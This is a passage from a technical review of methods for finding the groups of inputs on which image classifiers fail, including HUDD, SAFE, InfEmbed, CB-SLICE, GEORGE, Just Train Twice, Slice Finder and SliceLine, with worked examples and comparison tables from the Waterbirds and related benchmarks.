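In a simple layer, the contribution $z_{il}$ of unit $i$ to unit $l$ is the activation of $i$ times the weight of its connection to $l$, counting only positive weights. If unit $l$ has a relevance of 6 and two units contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. The relevance scores for one layer form a heatmap. HUDD uses heatmaps from the internal layers, which should retain less irrelevant detail, such as the background.

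HUDD scales the heatmaps from 0 to 1 and computes the distance between every pair. It starts with each image in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which splitting them further would barely make them tighter. HUDD does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and decides what they have in common.

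One of the models under test sorted images of eyes into eight gaze directions. HUDD found a cluster of eyes looking straight ahead, some of which the model had labelled "top centre" and others "top left". Both errors occurred because there was no class for looking straight ahead. Other clusters contained eyes with a barely visible pupil, or gaze angles close to the border between two classes. More training images may help with the borderline angles, but the model needs a new output class for eyes looking straight ahead.

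The cause an engineer infers from a cluster of failures is still a hypothesis. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022), a follow-up to HUDD, describes what the images in a cluster share only as "plausible causes".

In 2020, Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six models. Four worked on simulated images and detected gaze direction, closed eyes, head pose and facial landmarks. The other two recognised eyeglasses and traffic signs in photographs. HUDD grouped the failures into 14 to 20 clusters for five of the models and 71 for the landmark model, where it ran separately on each part of the face. An engineer who looked at five images per cluster would see between 1.5% and 23% of the failures.

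Fahmy and colleagues could check the causes because the simulators record settings such as the head angle for each image. They listed values at which they expected failures, such as angles on the border between two classes. They counted a cluster as explained if at least one setting had at most half its usual variance within the cluster and an average close to a listed value. Of HUDD's clusters, 13 of 15 for gaze, 15 of 17 for head pose and 8 of 14 for closed eyes met both conditions.

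The rule is lenient, though. For most settings, "close" meant within a quarter of the gap between neighbouring listed values, so an average that fell at random in the gap would pass half the time. Eight out of 14 is hardly better. The clusters that failed the check may be stronger evidence for HUDD. In two of the head-pose clusters, the faces showed white teeth, which were not on the list and were not visible in any training image.

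### SAFE: clustering failing images by appearance

HUDD needs access to the inside of the model, which a company that buys a finished network may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) replaces the heatmaps with features from VGG16, an image network trained on ImageNet. Its method, SAFE, therefore groups failures by appearance, on the assumption that failures that look alike share a cause. In the slowest cases, SAFE took three and a half minutes to extract features, while HUDD took 65 minutes to compute heatmaps.

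SAFE clusters the features with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions. An image is a "core" image if enough others lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. DBSCAN joins core images that lie within $\epsilon$ of each other into a cluster, adds their neighbours, and discards the remaining images as noise. Clusters can have any shape, and the tester doesn't have to choose how many there are. For 1,580 misclassified head poses, SAFE compressed 512 features to 256, set $\epsilon$ to 0.9 and the minimum number of neighbours to 9, and returned 20 clusters.

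SAFE treats a rare failure as noise if too few images resemble it, so an engineer won't see it. It can also divide the failures too coarsely. On the eyeglasses model, it typically returned two clusters for about 800 failures, compared with 14 from HUDD.

On the three models for which the researchers had listed failure-prone values, SAFE's clusters matched more of them than HUDD's did:

| Model under test | Listed values matched by SAFE (median of ten runs) | By HUDD |
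|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 92% | 71% |
| Closed eyes | 64% | 50% |
| Head pose | 80% | 60% |

This is surprising for a method that ignores how the model reached its answer. But SAFE also divided these three models' failures into more clusters (about 25 per model, compared with 14 to 17). Smaller clusters tend to be more uniform, and more clusters can match more values, so the comparison doesn't show that appearance is the better guide to cause.

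Clusters can be tested more directly when the causes of the failures are known. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 combinations of features, compression and clustering on six models. They altered test images in ways the models could not handle, such as blurring them, so they knew why the models failed on each one. With the best combinations, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared one cause. The clusters captured 96.7% of the causes, meaning that each of these causes accounted for most of the images in at least one cluster. The best combinations also performed well when some causes accounted for less than 10% of the failures.

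The best combination used features from a pretrained image network, as SAFE does, and compressed them to two dimensions before running DBSCAN. It beat the combinations based on heatmaps. But blur and poor lighting change how an image looks, which probably favours clustering by appearance. The result is weaker evidence about causes that don't change an image's appearance, such as a gap in the training data.

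In 2022, Attaoui and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise the cause from a few images. They asked 19 doctoral students to choose, from a prepared list, what the images in a cluster had in common. The students answered correctly 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, but five images seem to be enough. Choosing from a list is easier than finding a description unaided, however.

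### What retraining achieved

HUDD and SAFE can also select new training data. Engineers collect a pool of unlabelled images, the method picks those closest to the failure clusters, and the engineers label only these and retrain the model. To see whether the clusters helped, the researchers also retrained each model on a similar number of images drawn at random from the pool.

| Model under test | Original accuracy | Random selection | HUDD | SAFE |
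|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Closed eyes | 88.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| Head pose | 44.1% | 66.3% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Facial landmarks | 45.0% | 73.8% | 75.2% | 79.2% |
| Traffic signs | 81.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

Most of the improvement came from having more data. Adding random images raised the head-pose model's accuracy by 22 percentage points, and choosing the images with SAFE added only another three. The clusters mattered most for the closed-eye model, where SAFE left about half as many errors as random selection did. The researchers measured accuracy on the same test images whose failures had guided the selection, so some of SAFE's advantage may disappear on new data.

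### InfEmbed: clustering by the influence of training data

Wang and colleagues look for the cause of a prediction in the training data. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test input $z$ would change if the developers removed one training example $z'$ and retrained the model. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ measures how the loss on $z$ changes when each of the model's parameters changes slightly. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A training example has a strong influence if its gradient lines up with the test input's gradient, particularly in directions where the training loss is fairly flat.

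The influences of all training examples on one test input form its "influence explanation". Two inputs are wrong for the same reason, in this sense, if their influence explanations are similar. But a model trained on a million images would need a million numbers for each test input. InfEmbed therefore approximates $H^{-1}$ by $M\Lambda^{-1}M^{\top}$, which keeps only a limited number of directions, and represents each input by the much shorter vector

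$$\mu(z)=\Lambda^{-1/2}M^{\top}\nabla L(z).$$

The dot product of $\mu(z')$ and $\mu(z)$ approximates the influence of $z'$ on $z$, so inputs with nearby vectors have similar influence explanations. InfEmbed groups the vectors with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $K$ cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.

InfEmbed clusters all the test inputs, including those the model got right, so each slice has an error rate. The variant InfEmbed-Rule lets the tester set a maximum accuracy and a minimum size instead of the number of clusters. For the invented pedestrian detector, the tester might look for groups of at least 200 pedestrians with an accuracy below 80%. The algorithm keeps splitting the data until each group meets both criteria or falls below the minimum size.

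The calculation is easier to follow if we use only the gradients in the model's last layer and leave out $H$. The similarity of two inputs is then

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;x^{\top}x' .$$

Here $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, $p$ holds the predicted probabilities, and $x$ is the input's last-layer representation. Suppose the classes are "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and $x^{\top}x'=1$ for every pair of images. If the model missed two pedestrians, giving "pedestrian" probabilities of 10% and 20%, the similarity between the two images is $0.9\times0.8+0.9\times0.8=1.44$. The similarity between the first image and a false alarm, where the model gave "pedestrian" a probability of 90%, is −1.62. InfEmbed thus separates misses from false alarms without the error weight that Domino needs.

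The similarity between that first miss and a correct detection at 95% confidence is only 0.09, because the model's confident, correct predictions have very short vectors. Ordinary k-means might put these predictions in one cluster near zero, regardless of what the images show. Wang and colleagues rescale the cluster centres to the same length in every round. The nearest centre then depends only on a vector's direction, which should prevent such a cluster, so a correct detection can join the misses it resembles.

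A slice can be explained by finding its "opponents", the training examples that most harm the model's predictions on it. These could lead a developer to a batch of wrong labels, which a heatmap would not show. The tester needs the training data and the model's gradients, so the method can't be used on models available only through an online service. Approximating $H^{-1}$ takes most of the computing time.

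### CB-SLICE: clustering failures by concept

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin" and "asymmetry" for a photograph of a skin lesion, and then predicts the label from those concepts. In an intervention, a tester overwrites one concept to see how the label changes. *CB-SLICE*, published in 2026, uses interventions on these models to select concepts and name slices.

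The method starts from the validation inputs that the model got wrong and looks for "error-prone" concepts. For each input, it scores concept $i$ by how much an intervention is expected to change the label prediction:

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y).$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the model's probability that the concept is present, and $\hat y$ is its original label prediction. Its predictions after the tester sets the concept to absent or present are $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$, respectively. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The algorithm averages the scores over the failures in each true class and keeps the few highest-scoring concepts per class.

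The score doesn't depend on whether the model got the concept wrong. Suppose a model gives a pedestrian a probability of 20% because it gives the concept "legs visible" a probability of 10%. Setting the concept to present would raise the pedestrian probability to 90%, and setting it to absent would change nothing. The divergence for "present" is about 1.15, so the score is about 0.11. If the model had given the concept a probability of 1%, with the same effects, the score would be about 0.01. A confident mistake about a concept can therefore score lower than a hesitant one, although it can still be listed if the other concepts score lower.

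In the second step, the method clusters the failures by the error-prone concepts alone. It converts each probability to a logit, $\log\big(\hat c/(1-\hat c)\big)$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and fits a mixture of normal distributions. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{mixture}}+\lambda\,(\mathcal L_{\text{true}}+\mathcal L_{\text{predicted}}).$$

The first term is the usual negative log-likelihood of the mixture. The other two use small classifiers to infer an input's true concepts and its predicted concepts from its slice membership. The classifiers are accurate only if the members of each slice share both, so each slice should contain one kind of mistake.

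The third step names each slice. The algorithm intervenes on each concept again, but this time measures how much the probability of belonging to the slice changes. The concepts that change this probability most become the slice's keywords, each marked as present or absent.

One test used side-by-side pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, with their sum as the label. Eight concepts recorded which digit was on each side. The method found a slice in which the model read a right-hand 3 as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. The keywords showed that the model had predicted "2 on the right" and ruled out "3 on the right". The model apparently mistakes some styles of handwritten 3 for a 2, so more examples of those styles might help.

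Another slice held pairs of ones. The researchers had coloured 90% of these pairs red, and the model failed on some of the rest even though it had recognised both digits. The error came from the part of the model that turns concepts into a label, which had been trained on few pairs of ones that weren't red. The method is based on the reasoning that systematic errors must originate in the concept predictions, and this slice is an exception. It also needs a different fix, because better digit recognition would not help.

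The keywords can reveal a cause that a person looking at the images might miss. In a dataset of land and water birds, the model misclassified a group of landbirds on water as waterbirds. The keywords indicated that the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The water background, which a person would likely suspect first, is a weaker explanation because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly.

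This precision depends on having the right concepts. If nobody labelled the handwriting style or the lighting, the method can't identify it as a cause. The method also applies only to concept bottleneck models. A team with an ordinary network would have to train a bottleneck model for the analysis, and the two models might fail on different inputs. Building the bottleneck on top of the existing network, which *CB-SLICE* mentions as an option, could reduce this problem.

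### The missing denominator

HUDD, SAFE and CB-SLICE cluster only the failures. The size of a cluster then indicates what share of the failures belongs to a group $G$, but a failure slice is defined by the share of the group that fails. The two are related by

$$P(\text{failure}\mid G)=\frac{P(G\mid\text{failure})\;P(\text{failure})}{P(G)} .$$

The tester knows the overall error rate, $P(\text{failure})$, but can't work out how common the group is, $P(G)$, without counting the successes. Suppose 200 of the invented detector's 500 misses show people on a pavement in daylight, and half of all pedestrians in the test data fit this description.

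| Group | Misses | Share of all misses | Pedestrians | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a pavement in daylight | 200 | 40% | 5,000 | 4% |
| Partly hidden at night | 90 | 18% | 300 | 30% |

The pavement group is more than twice as large only because the test data contains so many people on pavements. Its error rate is below the overall rate of 5%. An engineer who saw only the misses would not know this and would probably start with that group.

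The head-pose model got 1,580 of 2,825 test images wrong, so every common pose would have many failures even if pose had no effect. Pose is also one of the main ways these images differ, so a clustering algorithm may well group the failures by pose whether or not pose caused them. The variance check in the HUDD study doesn't rule this out, because it compared each cluster with the rest of the failures. Counting the correctly classified images at the same angle would have been a better test.

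Fahmy and colleagues met a version of the problem when they selected images for retraining. Every new image is closest to some failure cluster, including images that the model handles correctly. They therefore limit the number of images that each cluster $C_i$ can take:

$$U_i=N\times s\times(1-\text{accuracy})\times\frac{|C_i|}{|C|} .$$

$N$ is the size of the test set, $|C|$ is the number of failures and $s$ is a fraction set by the labelling budget (0.3 in the paper's experiments). For the pedestrian detector, the limit would be 150 images in total, 27 of them for a cluster containing the 90 night misses. The limit keeps the selection small, but it assumes that the new images have the same error rate and the same mix of causes as the test data. It also doesn't give an error rate for any group.

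Ranking the clusters doesn't solve the problem either if the ranking uses only failures. The pavement group could still get a high coherence score from *CB-SLICE*, and it is large enough to avoid that method's penalty for very small slices.

Leaving correct predictions out of the search can still help. *CB-SLICE* suggests that its good benchmark results come partly from doing so, because correct predictions then can't blur the boundaries between types of failure. A tester can keep this advantage by clustering only the failures and then applying the resulting slicing function to all the test data.

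With SAFE, the tester can easily count every test image within $\epsilon$ of a core image and see how many the model got right, because VGG16 can compute features for any image. A mixture model's membership probabilities always add up to 1, so every success would go to some slice even if it resembled none of them. The tester therefore also needs a minimum density below which an input belongs to no slice. Heatmaps are harder to use because a correct prediction has a different output to trace back, so its heatmap may be far from those of similar failures.

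If the dataset records the property that engineers see in a cluster, they can count all the inputs that have it. With a simulator, they can generate new images with that property and measure the error rate on them.

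## Finding groups created by spurious correlations

A model that relies on a spurious correlation fails on inputs where the incidental feature and the label disagree. The X-ray model that relied on chest drains did worse on collapsed lungs without a drain. Such a model also tends to raise false alarms on healthy lungs with a drain, which Eyuboglu and colleagues list as a second slice. A tester who knows about the drain can write down both test classes before running the model. Several methods try to find such groups when nobody has named the feature.

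### Which birds the model gets wrong

Researchers have tried many of these methods on Waterbirds, a purpose-built dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The accuracies below are for an ordinarily trained model that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) used for comparison.

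| Label | Background | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | about 3,490 | 99.3% |
| Landbird | Water | about 180 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird | Water | about 1,060 | 96.3% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 72.6% |

The model gets more than a quarter of the birds wrong when the background doesn't match the bird. Breaking the results down by bird type alone, or by background alone, would mix a strong group with a weak one in each category. The average accuracy of 97.3% weights the groups by their share of the training data, where the two weak groups make up only 5%. In the test set, half of each type of bird is on each background, so the plain average would be about 85%.

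How heavily a model relies on the background depends on how long it trains. After one pass through the data, a model that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 recognised only 6.7% of the waterbirds on land in the test set, so it was nearly classifying by background alone. After 300 passes, a model classified virtually every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It recognised only 60% of waterbirds on land in new images, presumably because it had memorised the 56 training examples.

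If every training image has a group label, developers can train against the weakest group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the highest average loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. With this method and strong limits on overfitting, Sagawa and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the weakest of the four groups, to 91.4%. Methods without group labels have to infer the groups first. Researchers usually judge these methods by the worst-group accuracy after retraining, which measures the quality of the inferred groups only indirectly.

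### GEORGE: clustering within each class

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced GEORGE, which clusters each class in the model's embedding space. They expect weak groups to show up there because a prediction is a fixed function of the embedding. If two groups in a class had the same distribution in that space, the model would be equally accurate on both, so a large gap in accuracy implies that the groups are at least partly separate.

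GEORGE trains an ordinary model, takes the embeddings from its second-to-last layer and compresses them. It then clusters each class separately, so no cluster mixes landbirds with waterbirds. It chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares how close each point is to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. Standard clustering often missed small groups even when they were well separated, so GEORGE also tries a finer division and filters out the clusters that look spurious. It then trains a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keeps the version that does best on its worst validation cluster.

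The method needs no group labels at any step. In 2020, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%. On celebrity portraits, where the model has to recognise blond hair and does badly on blond men, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%, far short of the 89.3% that group DRO achieved with the true groups. Clustering embeddings from BiT, the external image network, raised this to 87.3%, but the model's own embedding worked better on the other datasets.

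### Just Train Twice: treating early errors as the weak group

In 2021, Liu and colleagues used a model's errors instead of clusters. They train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the training data, while it still relies heavily on the shortcut, and collect the training images it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the same data with each of these images repeated many times. On Waterbirds, the method worked best with 60 passes and 100 repeats, which raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%.

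The collected errors don't correspond to any one group. The proportions that Liu and colleagues report imply a set of roughly 257 images:

| Group | Images in the error set | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | about 137 | 53% |
| Landbirds on water | about 69 | 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | about 49 | 19% |
| Landbirds on land | about 4 | under 2% |

More than half of the errors are waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the early model does badly on waterbirds in general because they make up only 23% of the training images.

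The method works anyway because the repeats change what the background predicts. In the original data, fewer than 2% of the birds on land are waterbirds. After 100 repeats, more than half are, so a model that classifies every bird on land as a landbird would get most of them wrong in training.

### Environment inference: searching for the most revealing split

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, search for the groups directly by dividing the training data into two "environments". They look for the split that most exposes an ordinary model's reliance on the shortcut. If a model uses only the background, some split makes its outputs reliable in one environment and misleading in the other.

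Let $z_i$ be the model's raw output for image $i$, $p_i$ the resulting probability of "waterbird", and $y_i$ the label (1 for a waterbird, 0 for a landbird). The unknown $q_i(e)$ is the probability that image $i$ belongs to environment $e$. The search keeps the model fixed and chooses $q$ to maximise

$$\left\lVert\,\nabla_{w}\,\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w z_i,\,y_i\big)\right\rVert\quad\text{at } w=1 .$$

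This measures how much the loss in an environment would change if we multiplied all the outputs by a factor slightly different from 1. With the usual classification loss, image $i$ contributes $(p_i-y_i)\,z_i$ to the sum.

For example, about 85% of the birds on water in the training data are waterbirds. A model that uses only the background might give every bird on water an 85% chance of being a waterbird, which corresponds to a raw output of about 1.73. Each waterbird then contributes −0.26 and each landbird contributes +1.47. These contributions cancel out in a random split, where there are 85 waterbirds for every 15 landbirds, but not if the waterbirds and landbirds go into different environments. Among birds on land, the landbirds have negative contributions, so they join the waterbirds on water. The other environment then holds both weak groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

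Creager and colleagues prove that this is the most revealing split for a model that relies only on the shortcut. The proof does not cover an ordinary Waterbirds model, which also uses the bird itself, but the environments they found mostly followed the same pattern. They report that retraining with these environments improved worst-group accuracy by 18% relative to ordinary training.

Before using the result, a tester would need to separate the two failure slices mixed together in the weak environment, which requires only the labels. The search also estimates a separate probability for each training image, so it doesn't produce a slicing function that could sort new images.

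### FACTS and Bias-to-Text

Environment inference depends on a reference model that relies heavily on the shortcut, and an ordinary model may not. FACTS, a 2023 method by Yenamandra and colleagues, deals with this by amplifying the model's bias before looking for slices, according to *CB-SLICE*. To give an idea of what amplification can achieve, the table shows how many training images each model got wrong in the Waterbirds experiments, and how many of these were waterbirds on land. These counts are calculated from accuracies and error shares given by Sagawa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues.

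| Training | All errors | Waterbirds on land | Slice purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passes, usual settings | almost none | 0 | – | 0% |
| 300 passes, strong penalty on large weights | about 115 | 36 | 31% | 64% |
| 60 passes, strong penalty (Just Train Twice) | about 257 | 49 | 19% | 88% |
| One pass, usual settings | about 660 | 52 | 8% | 93% |

Stopping the biased model's training earlier captures more of the weak group among its errors, but also many more unrelated errors, because an undertrained model makes more ordinary mistakes. The tester therefore still has to slice the biased model's errors, and also has to check that the model under test fails on the same groups.

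Bias-to-Text, by Kim and colleagues, instead extracts keywords from captions of the images that the model got wrong. If the captions of misclassified landbirds often mention a lake, the model may be using lakes as a shortcut, and a tester can look for "lake" in the captions of new images. However, the captions come from a separate model with its own biases. In one example in *CB-SLICE*, Bias-to-Text attributed errors on portraits of women to the keyword "native". *CB-SLICE* considers this explanation incorrect and says it could mislead anyone trying to fix the model.

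Keywords also depend on the mix of images. Given the accuracies in the first table, if half of the waterbirds were on land, 88% of the misclassified waterbirds would be on land, and the captions would correctly suggest land as the background that causes errors. If only 5% were on land, as in the training data, that share would drop to 28%. Most of the captions would then describe water, and the keyword would indicate the group that the model classifies more accurately.

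### Group labels hidden in the tuning

The official Waterbirds validation set is balanced. Sagawa and colleagues could balance it because they placed the birds on the backgrounds themselves. They warn that developers would normally split a validation set off from the training data, which is skewed. A balanced set makes the weak groups much easier to find, even if the method never receives group labels.

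The mix of groups in the validation data affected GEORGE's results. Sohoni and colleagues got the 76.2% worst-group accuracy after reweighting the validation images to match the training data. When they used the balanced set without reweighting, the accuracy rose to 83.3%, close to the 83.8% they got by choosing the final model with the true group labels. They argue that validation data often has a different mix from the training data, but even then a tester can't count on the difference favouring an unknown group. The 2026 experiments in *CB-SLICE* avoid the problem by drawing the Waterbirds validation images from the training set. In those experiments, GEORGE's matched slices had an average purity of only 15% on an ordinary network.

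Just Train Twice uses group labels more directly. It doesn't need them for training, but Liu and colleagues chose the number of passes, the number of repeats and other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also tried choosing the settings by average accuracy, for their own method and two others. The other two are Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the final one, and CVaR DRO, which keeps training on the share of images with the highest current loss.

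| Method | Worst-group accuracy, tuned with group labels | Tuned on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice lost its advantage, doing about as well as the ordinary model in the GEORGE experiments (63.3%). Average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker limits on overfitting, and the table of training runs above suggests that both leave fewer errors for the method to collect.

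The method needs few labels. It still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, and 76.0% with half as many. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know about the spurious correlation before they can label the groups. This is circular for slice discovery, because a tester who can label birds by background already has the test classes.

Some later methods explicitly use group labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains its first model to predict groups from a small labelled set. The paper also cites a finding that balancing the classes alone can improve accuracy on weak groups. Part of the gain from inferred groups may therefore come from class balance, especially for Just Train Twice, whose error set is mostly waterbirds. Creager and colleagues also report that, in a careful comparison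 with fair tuning, no method of the type they use for training after splitting the data consistently beat ordinary training on new kinds of data.

*CB-SLICE* suggests choosing the number of slices by finding where the clustering loss levels off, which doesn't require group labels. On the pairs of handwritten digits, the loss levelled off at between five and ten slices, about where the recovery scores did too. This is encouraging, but it is only one artificial dataset, and the method still needs labelled concepts.

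### Groups for retraining and groups for testing

Retraining can work with badly defined groups. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues retrained the blond-hair model with group DRO, but replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as "smiling", which gave 64 groups. The worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training. Just Train Twice even benefited from impurity in its error set. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the set, the worst-group accuracy fell by six percentage points. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it by less than one point.

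A test class has to be purer, because every member that doesn't belong affects the score. On Waterbirds, GEORGE's best cluster for waterbirds on land had about 19% purity and about 91% coverage, so it held about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land and more than 200 other waterbirds. If the others were typical waterbirds on water, the model's error rate on the cluster would be about 8%, compared with 27% on waterbirds on land.

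Sohoni and colleagues measured how well the clusters reflect the true groups. Before retraining, accuracy was 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst true group. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst true group by 13 points, but on the worst cluster by only 1.5. A team that used the worst cluster as its test would have missed most of the improvement, and might miss a decline of the same size. On the celebrity portraits, the two figures rose by similar amounts, but the cluster figure was about 17 points too high both before and after retraining.

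The opposite happened with photographs of skin lesions, where the groups were good test classes but didn't help with retraining. About half of the benign lesions in this dataset appear next to a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. GEORGE separated out the benign images without a patch almost perfectly once Sohoni and colleagues had merged the relevant clusters. In 70% of the runs it also divided these images further, without having been told which lesions had needed a biopsy. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed one, compared with under 7% in every other cluster.

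The model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 for images without a patch and 0.875 for the biopsy cases. Group DRO hardly changed the two lower figures even with the true group labels, so these lesions may be harder to judge. They are still worth testing separately. Sohoni and colleagues point out that if a clinic set one decision threshold from the overall results, the model would detect a much smaller share of cancers among the biopsy cases than the clinic intended.

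## Searching combinations of named attributes

Most of the methods so far find a group first and then look for a description, but a search can also start from descriptions. The tester labels every input with attributes, which are named properties such as "night" or "partly hidden". A program then tries combinations of these and reports the ones with a high error rate. Each combination describes its slice, and the slicing function is a simple filter. The program also counts successes, so every slice has an error rate, unlike the clusters from HUDD and SAFE.

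In a table, the columns already contain the attributes. For images, someone or something has to supply them.

### Slice Finder

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder, which searches tables. A slice is a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "country is Germany and sex is male". For each slice $S$, the program compares the model's losses on the slice with those on the rest of the data, $S'$. It calculates an effect size $\phi$ and a test statistic $t$ (Welch's t-test):

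$$\phi=\sqrt2\;\frac{\mu_S-\mu_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}\,,\qquad t=\frac{\mu_S-\mu_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2/|S|+\sigma_{S'}^2/|S'|}} .$$

Here $\mu$ is an average loss, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the losses and $|S|$ is the number of inputs. The effect size measures how large the difference is, and $t$ measures how hard it is to explain by chance. In the invented pedestrian example, if a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a detection as 0, the 300 people partly hidden at night have an effect size of 0.73 and a $t$ of 9.7. With only ten people and three misses in the group, the effect size would be almost the same (0.70), but $t$ would drop to about 1.7, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

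The program tries single conditions first, then pairs, then triples. Once a slice passes both tests, the program reports it and doesn't search for narrower slices inside it. This keeps the list short but can hide the worst part of a slice. Suppose 1,500 of the pedestrians appear at night, and the detector misses 90 of the 300 who are partly hidden and 50 of the other 1,200. "Night" then has an error rate of 9.3% and an effect size of 0.20. At a threshold of 0.2, the program reports "night" and never tries "partly hidden at night". At 0.4, a value Chung and colleagues used in their experiments, "night" falls below the threshold and the search continues. Their interface has a slider that makes it easy to try several thresholds.

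Testing many slices also produces false alarms. With eight independent tests of harmless slices at the 5% level, there is a 34% chance of flagging at least one. Slice Finder limits this with α-investing. The search starts with a small amount of allowed error, each test uses up some of it, and each significant result adds to it. Unlike the better-known corrections, this procedure doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance, so it suits a search that a user may stop or extend at any time.

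In 2018, Chung and colleagues tried the program on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The top slice was married people (14,065 of about 30,000), with an effect size of 0.58. The next two slices, husbands and wives, were largely the same people. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a similar search that extends the most statistically significant candidates first.

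### SliceLine: one score for error and size

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, rank slices by a single score. Gannamaneni and colleagues use it in this form:

$$\text{score}(S)=\alpha\,\frac{\bar e_S-\bar e_D}{\bar e_D}-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|} .$$

$D$ is the full dataset, and $\bar e_S$ and $\bar e_D$ are the error rates on the slice and on $D$. The first term rewards a high error rate, the second penalises a small slice, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. The full dataset scores 0. With the default $\alpha$ of 0.95, groups from the pedestrian example score as follows (the third is a smaller group added for comparison).

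| Group | Pedestrians | Error rate | Reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden at night | 300 | 30% | 4.75 | 1.62 | 3.13 |
| Everyone at night | 1,500 | 9.3% | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| A smaller group | 100 | 30% | 4.75 | 4.95 | −0.20 |

Unlike Slice Finder, SliceLine ranks the hidden pedestrians above everyone at night, because it can keep searching inside a slice that already scores well.

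The number of combinations makes the search difficult. With 72 attributes of two values each, there are 477,120 combinations of three values. A program can't discard a slice just because its error rate is low, since a narrower slice inside it may have a much higher one. However, adding a condition never increases the number of inputs or errors, so if a slice is below the minimum size, every slice inside it is too.

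The program can also prune by the number of errors. In the pedestrian example, the default minimum size is 1% of the data, or 100 people. If a slice contains 31 misses, the best possible narrower slice would keep all 31 and only 69 other people, and even that would score slightly below 0. The program can then discard the slice and every combination inside it without missing anything that scores above 0. Sagadeeva and Boehm report that such pruning, together with fast matrix calculations, makes an exact search feasible even on datasets with many columns. An implementation from Apache, the open-source software foundation, needs only a table of attributes and a list of errors, so it works with any kind of model.

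### Letting a helper model supply the attributes

*HiBug* applied this approach to images by asking ChatGPT to suggest attributes and using models that handle both images and text to identify those attributes. *HiBug2*, which first appeared in January 2025 under the title *DebugAgent*, found that the suggested attributes mostly described the main object and neglected the background and image quality.

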